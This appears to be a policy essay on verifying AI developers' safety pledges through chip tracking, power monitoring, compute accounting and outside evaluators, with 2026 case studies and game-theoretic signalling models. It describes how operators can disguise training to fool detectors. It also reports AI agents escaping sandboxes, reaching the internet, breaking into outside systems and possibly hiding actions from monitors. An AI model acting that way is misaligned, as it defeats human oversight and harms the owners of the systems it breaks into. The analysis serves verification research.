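Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than look for data centers, because only a few companies make advanced chips and new methods may let several small sites train one model together. Owners would register each chip and its location. Inspectors would count the chips, check their serial numbers and install cameras to make sure nobody removed any chips. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to similar continuous monitoring under the START arms control treaty.

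A chip could also help prove its location remotely. Servers in known places would send it a message and time the reply. Because the signal can't travel faster than light, the delay would limit how far away the chip could be. The chip would use a secret key stored inside it to prove that the reply was its own, so a state that extracted the key could fake the location.

Multiplying the number of chips by the hours they are available gives the total chip-hours, which is 43.2 million for the reserved chips. In a method called compute accounting, the operator can record which job used which hours, and inspectors can then try to confirm the entries. They only need to confirm enough of them to show that the remaining hours are too few for a forbidden job.

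At the assumed speed, a GPT-4-sized training run takes about 13.9 million chip-hours. Inspectors could rule one out by confirming how a little over 29.3 million of the 43.2 million chip-hours were used, or about 68 percent. A promise to use the chips only for safety is much harder to check, because a violation could occur in any unconfirmed hour, and inspectors would also have to know the purpose of every confirmed hour.

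The accounts can also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Developers often repeat some calculations during training to save memory, so a job can take more operations than its description suggests. An operator could claim to be repeating calculations while using the computing time for something else.

### Training or inference

Most attempts to identify a workload from outside focus on distinguishing training from inference. During inference, a model only runs forward, from a request to an answer. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change the model's numbers and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. An update then applies the changes. The update mostly moves data to and from memory, so the chip's power use dips briefly. When thousands of chips train a model together, they also pause about once a second to exchange results, which makes the whole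 site's power use rise and fall.

Researchers published several experiments based on these signs in 2026. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested nine models of Nvidia chip. They collected nine readings once a second from the chips' built-in counters, including power, temperature and memory use. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and measured the current 10 million times a second, instead of relying on the chip's own readings.

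In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) also put a probe on an H200, but looked for any departure from recordings of the work the operator had declared. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied whole sites by simulating a power meter at the entrance to a data center.

| Study | Result overall or without disguise | Result when the operator disguises training |
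|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detection of the hardest disguises when the classifier had not seen them before |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy | At least 99% detection for three disguises; 48–88% for a fourth, rising to at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | 100% detection of openly run training | At least 99.9% detection in five-second recordings |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% detection in five-minute observations | Up to 73% of five-minute observations missed, but at least 87% of runs caught within a day |

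#### How operators can disguise training

An operator can disguise training by slowing it down, breaking each update into small pieces or mixing it with real inference. Rahman and Tajdari, like Gargiulo and Kulp, had most trouble with a disguise based on low-rank adaptation, a method that changes only a small part of a model. When the operator mixes this kind of training with a lot of inference, the updates become short and infrequent. Gargiulo and Kulp caught most of the cases they had missed by looking for the dip in power during an update. Their four disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent.

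Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds in which they invented new disguises and then retrained their classifier to catch them. In the last round, they gave the evader a copy of the classifier. One tactic was to train only while the copy put the probability of training below 30 percent, and otherwise switch to other work. The tactics in this round evaded the existing classifier up to 94 percent of the time. After retraining, the classifier caught every disguise it had been trained on but still missed many unfamiliar ones. An inspector would therefore need to keep the classifier secret and regularly test it against new disguises.

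A more basic weakness of the built-in counters is that the operator's software reads them and could return invented numbers. Rahman and Tajdari's results assume tamper-resistant counters, which don't yet exist. Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, doesn't rely on the counters and looks for signs of activity in changes to computation timing and memory delays. These measurements can show that a chip is in use, but they aren't enough to identify the job. An external probe avoids false readings, but someone has to install it beside the chips and guard it.

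#### Recording the permitted work first

Kimpson's method follows a suggestion by Scher and Thiergart. An inspector briefly gets access to the code, confirms that the chips are doing permitted work and records their power use. Later, the inspector only checks whether the power use still matches the record, so nobody has to predict every way of disguising forbidden work.

In Kimpson's test, the permitted work was inference and idling. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically after three seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too little evidence to estimate a rate, but if every chip behaved the same way, 20,000 chips would produce about 2,300 false alarms an hour. An inspector would have to look for alarms on many chips at once, which a large training run should produce.

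The method depends on an honest recording. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed one type of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. An operator could try this by training secretly during the inspector's visit. The experiment is also only an early test, since it used a single chip and a very small model.

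#### Measuring power for a whole site

A meter at the entrance to a data center requires less access than a probe on every chip. It also picks up a weaker signal, because many jobs share the same power supply, and the rhythm of training drifts as chips overheat or slow down. In a simulation, Kimpson and colleagues tracked this rhythm with a technique borrowed from sonar and the search for gravitational waves, and found that two readings a second were enough to do so.

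Of eight disguises, only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step often defeated the method. This variation didn't slow the chips, but it made learning less efficient. In small trials, the operator needed 93 to 267 percent more computation to get the same result. If large models needed as much extra computation, the 20,000 reserved chips could complete roughly one hidden GPT-4-sized run instead of three, which would still break the developer's promise.

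The result is encouraging for inspectors, but it comes from artificial power data rather than a working data center. Other jobs with a similar rhythm can also set off the detector.

None of these experiments tried to separate safety training from capability training. Power measurements probably can't do so, because a developer can change what a model learns by changing the training examples while the chips perform almost the same operations. Detecting training on the reserved chips also wouldn't prove that the developer had lied, since safety work can involve training, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or only inference, as in many evaluations.

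### Limits on data links between chips

Inspectors can be more confident that chips aren't running a forbidden type of workload if the connections between the chips can't support it. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data center into pods of 128 chips. Within a pod, the chips would exchange data at normal speeds, which can exceed 400 gigabits a second, but the pod's connection to everything else would carry only 1 megabit a second. Inspectors could check the cables and switches without seeing any code.

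The proposal relies on large training runs exchanging far more data than inference does. Scher and Thiergart illustrate this with Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion adjustable numbers. For inference, a pod mainly needs to receive text, divided into short pieces called tokens. A token is at most 17 bits, and a pod of 128 chips can process about 40,000 tokens a second, so it needs about 85 kilobytes a second.

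In training, each pod works on different data and has to share its proposed change to every number in the model. At 16 bits per number, those changes total about 810 gigabytes. Llama's chips shared them every 6.2 seconds, which requires 131 gigabytes a second in each direction, about 1.5 million times as much as inference needs.

A developer could try to get around the limit by exchanging less data. Research on training over slow connections suggests that pods might share their changes 100 times less often and compress them by a factor of 100. They would then need about 13 megabytes a second. The proposed limit of 1 megabit (0.125 megabytes) a second would still be about 100 times too slow for such training, but fast enough for text inference.

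These figures are illustrative, and better methods for training over slow connections could defeat the limit. Under the limit, a pod would take about 75 days to load the Llama model, so operators would need a switch that occasionally allowed a fast connection. Work with images or video might be impossible. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden radio links, and Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

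The limit would divide the 20,000 reserved chips into 156 pods. In 90 days, one pod can perform about 4 × 10²³ operations, or 2 percent of the estimated total used to train GPT-4. As long as the limit held, the rival could be fairly sure that the developer wasn't using these chips to train another GPT-4, even without seeing any of the developer's research.

The rival still wouldn't know what the pods were doing. A pod could train a small model to resist jailbreaks or to write better code. It could also run AI research agents, which the developer could assign to safety or capability work. The limit would also prevent some safety work, such as training a very large model across many pods to behave more reliably.

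### Re-running declared jobs

To learn more, inspectors need evidence about the content of the job. They can get it by repeating parts of the job elsewhere, which doesn't require publishing the developer's code. During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and records the data, the settings and the starting values for any random choices. Inspectors choose two checkpoints, repeat the training between them on a computer cluster that both sides trust, and compare the result with the later checkpoint.

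Inspectors need to repeat only a small part of a large job. If a developer has invented 5 percent of the stretches in its records, repeating 60 stretches chosen at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one invented stretch. The trusted cluster can report only whether the results match, so the rival never has to see the model.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that inspectors must establish both that the declared jobs took place as described and that nothing undeclared took place. Re-running the declared jobs provides evidence only about those jobs. A developer might carry out a safety project as declared and also run something else on the same chips.

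#### Hidden work beside a declared job

A power meter might reveal the extra work, but energy is an imprecise measure of computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much energy an Nvidia A100 chip uses per operation. With 16-bit numbers, it used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending partly on the data. An operator could choose data that requires little energy, while an inspector who saw only the total would have to allow for data that requires more. That leaves up to 1.09 picojoules unexplained for each declared operation. A hidden operation could use as little as about 0.51 picojoules, so each declared operation could mask about two hidden ones.

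Hidden work also needs free time on the chip, so the risk is greatest when declared jobs use only part of its capacity. In the worst case, declared work takes up 42 percent, leaving 58 percent for hidden work. That hidden work could reach 1.16 times the chip's full speed in the declared format, assuming it uses simpler numbers that the chip can process twice as fast.

That figure is an upper limit and probably an overestimate. Kimpson and colleagues hid 41% of the chip's capacity when they ran a disguised workload. The least demanding operations in the calculation also multiply zeros, which does no useful work.

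The upper limit falls to 0.059 if inspectors can re-run the declared work, know the chip's clock speed and make several assumptions about the hidden work. But no deployable method can yet measure the clock speed from outside, and without that speed the limit stays at about one even if inspectors re-run the declared work. These measurements come from individual chips, and nobody has extended the calculation to a whole data center.

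#### From content to purpose

Re-running only works if both sides trust the cluster, and a developer might still design data or code to pass the check while concealing something. States may refuse to hand over the records, which may contain some of a government's most sensitive information. Scher and Thiergart also discuss a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip in a tamper-proof box and compare the chip's memory with the declared job. They think engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. But Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies they discuss have yet to be built or properly tested.

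Even if re-running works perfectly, it tests only whether a developer's records are accurate, so a developer that accurately records a job to improve a model's programming will pass. To check the promise about the 20,000 chips, inspectors would have to use the trusted cluster to find out what the training was for, such as which answers it rewarded and which test scores the developer was trying to raise. The cluster could provide this information without releasing the data itself. Inspectors could then distinguish training a model to refuse dangerous requests from training it to write code.

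They would still disagree about some jobs, such as research on supervising a strong model with a weaker one, which can serve both safety and capability. Baker and colleagues make a related point about agreements in general. Inspectors may be able to confirm that a model stayed below a limit on operations or test scores, but deciding whether that limit achieves its purpose requires a separate analysis.

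### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

A promise about a share of computing power raises all of these problems. In mid-2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team. Fortune (2024) reported that the company never kept the promise, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though its total never came close to 20 percent. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the share at around 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

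Outsiders can't easily check these numbers, and even people at OpenAI seem to have been unsure what the company had promised. Quartz reported that one person said it was unclear whether the team should receive 20 percent or 5 percent a year for four years. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz's request for comment.

A company that is growing quickly could advertise very different amounts of computing power as a 20 percent pledge. Suppose its computing power doubles each year, from 100 units in the first year to 800 in the fourth, for a total of 1,500. If the team gets 20 percent each year, it receives 300 units. If the 20 percent is divided across the four years, the team gets 5 percent each year, or 75 units. If the company pledges a fifth of its first-year computing power, spread over all four years, the team gets only 20 units, or 1.3 percent of the total.

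The age of the hardware matters too. If a fifth of a company's chips are older and each do a third as much work as the rest, they provide only about 8 percent of the company's operations. A rival would think the company had kept its promise if it counted chips, but not if it counted operations.

The company also has to decide which jobs count toward the share. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the New Yorker that the company would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects." A company that counted all safety-adjacent projects could include much of the training that makes its products more useful. To check the share, an outsider would need to know the company's total computing power and what the jobs it classed as safety work involved.

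Satellites and power meters could not have revealed how OpenAI divided its chips among its teams. The public learned most of what it knows about the pledge from people familiar with the team who talked to reporters. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programs and staff interviews among their main methods of verification, partly because they need no new technology. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A rival would probably learn less this way about a secret government project, because fewer people would know how much computing power went to safety, and those who did might face prison for revealing it.

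## What a rival can infer from pledges, pauses and outside evaluators

A rival that can't tell what each project or chip is for can still look at a developer's overall posture, where misclassifying a few projects matters less. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats a film's estimate that more than 20,000 people work on artificial general intelligence and fewer than 200 specifically on AI safety. A film is a weak source, and the figures describe the whole field rather than one company. But even if the number of safety researchers were five times as high, it would be only about 1,000, or 5 percent of 20,000. An observer can see that imbalance without deciding whether interpretability counts as safety work.

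Posture also includes what a developer does when safety gets in the way of speed. Any developer can easily call a project safety work, whether it means to race or would rather hold back. Delaying a model for six months is harder to imitate, because a racing developer would have to give up speed, which it wants most.

### Cheap signals and costly ones

Jervis drew this distinction in a 1970 book, eight years before his article on the security dilemma. Snyder's *Robert Jervis* explains that he separated signals, which an actor can send "on the cheap," from indices, which are too costly or too much a part of the actor's makeup to fake. A government's promise of peace is a signal, while the absence of any army near the border is an index. Political scientists now usually speak of "cheap talk" and "costly signals."

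A step isn't informative just because a developer gives something up to take it. If a cautious developer and a reckless one would lose the same amount by pausing, and both would accept that loss, a pause doesn't help anyone tell them apart. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) finds that trustworthy actors can reassure each other if they will take more risk for cooperation than untrustworthy ones will.

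*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) presents a two-round version of Kydd's model. A "benign" player gets 2 from mutual cooperation, 1 from defecting alone, 0 from mutual defection and −1 from cooperating alone. A "hostile" player has the first two values swapped, so it would rather exploit a partner than cooperate with one. The second round uses these payoffs, and the first round multiplies them by *α*, which sets the stakes of that round.

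Suppose each player thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the other is benign. A hostile player that cooperates in the first round to hide its intentions loses *α*, whatever the other player does. In return, it has a 20 percent chance of fooling a benign opponent in the second round and gaining 2, an average gain of 0.4. Pretending therefore leaves it worse off on average if *α* is above 0.4.

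A benign player gains *α* by cooperating in the first round if the other is benign and loses *α* if the other is hostile, for an average loss of 0.6*α*. Cooperating also gives it a 20 percent chance of mutual cooperation in the second round, again worth 0.4, so it will take the risk if *α* is below about 0.67. When the first round is worth between 40 and 67 percent of the second, only benign players cooperate in it, so they can recognize each other.

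Kydd showed that such a range exists however little the players trust each other, but it can be narrow. If trust falls to 10 percent, *α* has to be between 0.20 and 0.25, and two governments probably can't adjust the stakes of a real bargain that finely.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on people in a laboratory. As Kydd predicted, benign players recognized each other best when the first-round stakes were intermediate. But the effect was much smaller than the model implies, and benign pairs still often failed to cooperate. Low initial trust also made cooperation harder, although in the model initial trust shouldn't matter once the stakes are right. Costly signals probably work between governments too, but a government that sends one shouldn't count on it to fully convince the other side.

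### How much one signal should change a rival's mind

In a simple assurance game, each side gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races while its rival holds back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. Holding back is the better choice when the probability that the rival will hold back is more than two thirds. At exactly two thirds, both choices are worth about 2.67 on average.

Suppose a government thinks a foreign developer is equally likely to be restrained or racing, and the developer then announces that it will put safety first. If 90 percent of restrained developers and 70 percent of racing ones would say so, then among 100 of each kind, 160 would make the announcement, and 90 of those would be restrained. The announcement should therefore raise the government's estimate that the developer is restrained from 50 percent to 56 percent (90/160), which is still too low to make restraint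 worthwhile.

A step that requires sacrifice changes the estimate more. Starting from even odds, if 60 percent of restrained developers would take the step and only 10 percent of racing ones would, the probability that a developer who takes it is restrained rises to 60/70, or 86 percent. At that probability, restraint is the rival's better choice by a comfortable margin.

| | Restrained developers that do it | Racing developers that do it | Probability of restraint if the developer does it | Probability if it doesn't |
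|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 90% | 70% | 56% | 25% |
| Costly step | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |

These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The last column shows that a rival can learn more from a developer's refusal to make a promise that is easy to make than from the promise itself. Nearly every restrained developer would make the announcement, so a rival has reason to suspect one that stays silent.

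A racing developer willing to make the announcement once would probably repeat it, in which case the repetitions add no evidence. If three announcements were instead independent, they would together raise the probability to 68 percent, just over the threshold.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it manages the risks of its most capable models. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

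Anyone could see the change by comparing the old policy with the new one. The change did not stop any safety work. The original promise was easy to make, but others might have overtaken a developer that kept it.

A rival could take the withdrawal of the promise as a sign that Anthropic had decided to race. But a developer in an assurance game would also withdraw the promise if it feared holding back alone. Because both kinds of developer had reason to withdraw it, the withdrawal should change a rival's estimate of Anthropic's intentions only moderately.

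If two developers adopt the new condition and neither has a significant lead, neither will pause. The promise therefore has no effect in a close race, which is when models of AI races usually predict the most danger. Each developer also judges for itself whether its lead is significant, and that judgment depends on unreleased models that a rival can't see.

The change is hard to explain simply as a decision to race, because later that year, in August, Anthropic paused some of its training, and in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for slower development of the most advanced models.

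### The training pauses of August and September

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work after their models broke into outside organizations' systems during tests. According to Axios, OpenAI said on August 18 that it had imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement learning aimed at deployment. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic said in a post on August 31 that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

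Outsiders knew of these pauses mainly because the companies announced them. It is hard to judge how much the delay hurt OpenAI. AFP reported that the company began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3, six days after the training run resumed. But the run may have been for a later model, in which case the delay would show up only in that model's release date.

Anthropic's pause directly stopped some safety work, because it halted tests meant to find out how dangerous the company's models were. OpenAI's pause may have too, since developers also use reinforcement learning to make models refuse harmful requests.

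#### OpenAI's 11 days in September

More is publicly known about OpenAI's next pause. On September 20, one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of those models resumed on October 1.

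Outsiders could not easily have confirmed the dates of OpenAI's training pause. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the resumption on October 23, more than three weeks after it happened. During those weeks, a rival relying on the company's announcements could have thought the pause was still on and held back in response.

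OpenAI's eleven-day pause would use up about a third of a one-month lead over the nearest rival. But a developer intent on winning the race might have paused too, because agents that escape into other people's computers expose a company to lawsuits and regulation, and may damage its own systems. OpenAI also used the time to improve its defenses, which it will need to train stronger agents. The pause is therefore better evidence that OpenAI took the danger seriously than that it would hold back when only its rivals stood to benefit.

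The pause also applied to safety work. The Press Trust of India quoted OpenAI as saying that the pause covered evaluation and tool use as well as training for its most capable models. Safety researchers who needed those models for tests would have had to wait. The company did run teams of AI agents that tried to break out of its restricted environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, though The Tribune quoted OpenAI as saying it found no easy route that also hid them from its monitors.

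A pause that covers evaluations as well as training halts some safety research, but a suspicious rival can check it more easily. Any running job is a violation, so a developer can't excuse a training run by calling it an evaluation. This works only if someone can inspect the chips.

OpenAI's tests also led to a disclosure that outsiders could check. The company found and reported a way for attackers to exploit Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in the source code in February without realizing it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They have since released updated versions and published a record of the flaw. Reporting the flaw is some evidence that OpenAI wasn't saving such flaws for attacks, just as it would be for a state.

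The repairs to OpenAI's own systems are harder to check. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times.

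### The offer to let evaluators inside

On September 12, Amodei promised to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. These embedded evaluators could watch models during training and internal use, before public release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that the Hugging Face attack arose at this stage, so testing only the finished model could not have caught it.

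A developer risks little by making a pledge, but letting in outside evaluators is riskier because they may find something embarrassing and publish it. How much that would worry a racing developer depends on the terms of the evaluators' access.

#### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started work. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, six METR employees get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, but they don't get user data, legal information or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot bar METR from publishing its findings, but it can ask for redactions within narrow categories it defined in advance.

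That gives METR's reports much more weight than Anthropic's word alone, but they will still leave out some of what a rival would most like to know. Anthropic cites information about computing power and training as examples of what it can't share publicly, and a rival would need such information to judge whether the company was holding back.

Anthropic's other arrangements look less independent. It named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide notes that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture has an obvious reason to be lenient if it hopes to sell more of Anthropic's products.

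#### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-like access.

Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with access to saved versions of the model and records from its training. Goodfire will report its findings mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

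Apollo's terms show how a restriction can give a rival information. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. A rival reading the report would then know that something is missing, but not what.

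Employees also have to feel free to talk. OpenAI fired three people that autumn for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to a CNBC report carried in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe the company fired them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, other employees may now say less to evaluators, and one of the two says former colleagues are afraid to speak.

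#### What a clean report would tell a rival

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these arrangements may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions. To see how much access matters in the earlier example, suppose evaluators who see nearly everything would give a good report to 90 percent of restrained developers and 30 percent of racing ones. A good report then raises the probability of restraint from 50 to 75 percent, enough for a rival to hold back. If the developer controls what evaluators see, and 70 percent of racing developers can get a good report, the probability rises only to 56 percent, which makes the evaluation no more informative than the announcement was.

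Even a thorough outside evaluation may not show a rival whether a developer is racing. Apollo and METR are investigating whether OpenAI's models misbehave and whether the company would catch them. A developer could pass on both counts while racing as fast as it can. A foreign government would also have to trust evaluators the developer chose.

The arrangements have added some safety work and haven't stopped any. Their value as signals will become clearer when an evaluator finds something serious, because a restrained developer would let the evaluator publish the finding, while a developer that is racing would be tempted to block it.

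### The White House accord and the US-China dialogue

On September 29, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large American AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies pledged to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and President Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing." The text and the signatures are public, but the companies gave up very little by signing, and none was required to stop any work.

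If all restrained companies and all racing ones would sign an accord, seeing a company sign gives an observer no reason to change their estimate of whether it is restrained. A refusal might have been informative, but a company that wanted to race had no reason to draw attention to itself by refusing.

The accord may have made an earlier promise easier to weaken. When OpenAI announced its November agreements, it said they fulfilled its commitments under the accord but, as Mowshowitz points out, did not mention Altman's stronger promise from September 12. Mowshowitz considers it plausible that the agreements satisfy the accord, which requires much less than Altman promised.

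The United States and China also began with commitments that were easy to make. After a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced on September 25 that the two governments would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on advanced AI. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. Outsiders could see the announcements, but neither government had to give up a project, and no capability or safety work stopped.

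The channel could become more informative if the governments use it. In July, OpenAI didn't know for several days that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese laboratory and Washington reported it before the laboratory noticed, the report would be embarrassing and reveal a weakness. A government planning a covert attack would be much less likely to make such a report.

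### When it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities

Evaluators and published test results can also reveal how capable a developer's systems are. That information affects a race differently than evidence of restraint does, and it can make the race safer or more dangerous.

Emery-Xu and colleagues study this with a model of two states racing to build a dangerous technology. It extends the 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, but here the state with the better performance doesn't always win. If the states' performances are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

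*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)),

where *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718 and *m* measures how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.2, a state has a 55 percent chance of winning if *m* is 1, 77 percent if *m* is 6 and 98 percent if *m* is 20.

The paper compares three situations. In the first, neither state knows even its own capability. In the second, each knows its own but not its rival's. In the third, both capabilities are public.

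The race is never more dangerous when states don't know their own capability than when they do. A state that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind has no particular reason to gamble. A strong state that learns its own capability can be careful, but a weak one learns that it is probably behind and cuts corners to catch up.

Making capabilities public has two opposite effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because the laggard gains little by taking risks and the leader can relax. But states that discover they are close cut safety sharply, since a little extra performance might decide the race. Public knowledge makes disaster less likely when the race is not very decisive, and more likely when it is highly decisive and enmity is high. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, the switch comes when decisiveness (*m*)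 is 6.

#### Missiles, satellites and bombs

They illustrate the model with four historical cases.

| | Small gap with a capable leader | Large gap with a capable leader |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities private** | South Africa's nuclear program: low risk | Race for intercontinental missiles: high risk |
| **Capabilities public** | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

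An unproven claim of strength can lead a rival to build more weapons, as it did in the missile race. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages." He hoped the United States would believe it was far behind and give way. The U.S. Air Force did believe this, but the country responded by building missiles quickly. By 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Four years later, the United States had more than 1,000.

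Sputnik, launched in the same year as Khrushchev's boast, publicly demonstrated Soviet capability. President Eisenhower then gave priority to a satellite program he had allowed to proceed slowly, and the United States launched its first satellite four months after Sputnik.

These cases help explain the mechanism but are weak evidence for it. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and some fit loosely. South Africa, for example, had built six nuclear weapons by 1990, but the leaders were superpowers, so it is an odd case of a small gap with a capable leader. The missile race fits loosely too, because the supposed laggard ended it far ahead.

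#### Applying the model to AI developers

Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness, *m*, to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, and low when researchers still have to search widely for an idea that works. They give the example of nuclear weapons in 1939 and 1940, when estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists on several sides still published important results. When the estimates narrowed, the American government spent heavily and pressed ahead despite worries about safety.

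Training a larger version of a familiar model looks more like the later stage of that work. If so, revealing that two developers are almost level could lead both to cut corners. Basic research into new kinds of AI is closer to the early stage, and openness about it may be safer.

The model also covers races in which the loser's technology can cause a disaster too. AI fits that description, since several companies' models broke into real systems in 2026. Suppose the winner and the loser contribute equally to overall safety, enmity is 0.6 and neither state knows its capability. If the states would have accepted some risk when only the winner's safety counted, each now chooses a safety level 30 percent lower. Each invests less in safety because part of the benefit goes to its rival if the rival wins.

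The model does not cover evidence about intentions, because in it each state already knows how much the other minds losing and neither can show that it has committed to being careful. An evaluator could provide some of this evidence by reporting whether a developer's safeguards work and whether the developer stopped training when it said it did. It would be riskier to report how close the developer's strongest unreleased AI system is to a rival's, particularly if the two are nearly level.

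## Inspection, secrecy and rules that separate safety work from capability work

Outsiders who check a developer's safeguards also learn things about its models that a rival could use. Arms control has long had the same problem. A state will accept limits on its weapons only if it can tell whether the other side is cheating, but inspectors with enough access to detect cheating may also see things that would help their own side in a war.

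In 2023, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe published a theory of why states can manage this tradeoff for some technologies and not others. Their first variable, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. Almost every weapon has a civilian counterpart, and when distinguishability is low, a state can hide a weapons program inside a peaceful one, so its rivals need closer inspection. Their second variable, integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When integration is high, inspectors can learn about much more than the weapon they came to check. Inspectors counting battleships at a shipyard may see every other ship there, while inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about tanks.

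| | Niche technology | Highly integrated technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles to an agreement | Inspection gives a lot away, but states need little of it |
| **Hard to distinguish** | States need close inspection but can tolerate it | Arms-control dead zone: states need close inspection and can't tolerate it |

Vaynman and Volpe address how much harder or easier technology makes an agreement when politics and the balance of power are the same. They don't claim that technology alone decides whether states reach one.

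### Evidence from 24 weapon technologies

They tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves in the modern era. Each had to be a weapon or a platform that carries weapons. They left out components (such as microprocessors), technologies that only improve weapons (such as electricity), support functions (such as communications), and manufacturing methods. Some technologies changed enough over time to count more than once, which gave 29 cases.

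They scored each case as high or low on distinguishability based on whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether they follow different development paths, whether states deploy them differently, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. They scored integration separately for military and civilian use, based on how many tasks the technology performs and how much each additional unit costs. They then searched arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010, histories of failed talks and government records for signs that worries about detection or disclosure had influenced the outcome.

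| Type of technology | Cases | Examples | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable, niche | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970; early satellites | Agreements with few technical obstacles |
| Indistinguishable, niche | 6 | Nuclear technology; chemical weapons | Some agreements, with close inspection or a narrow scope |
| Distinguishable, highly integrated | 16 | Warships; aircraft; artillery | Many agreements, with limited inspection or none |
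| Indistinguishable, highly integrated | 5 | Cyber weapons; drones; satellites since 1970 | Almost no agreements |

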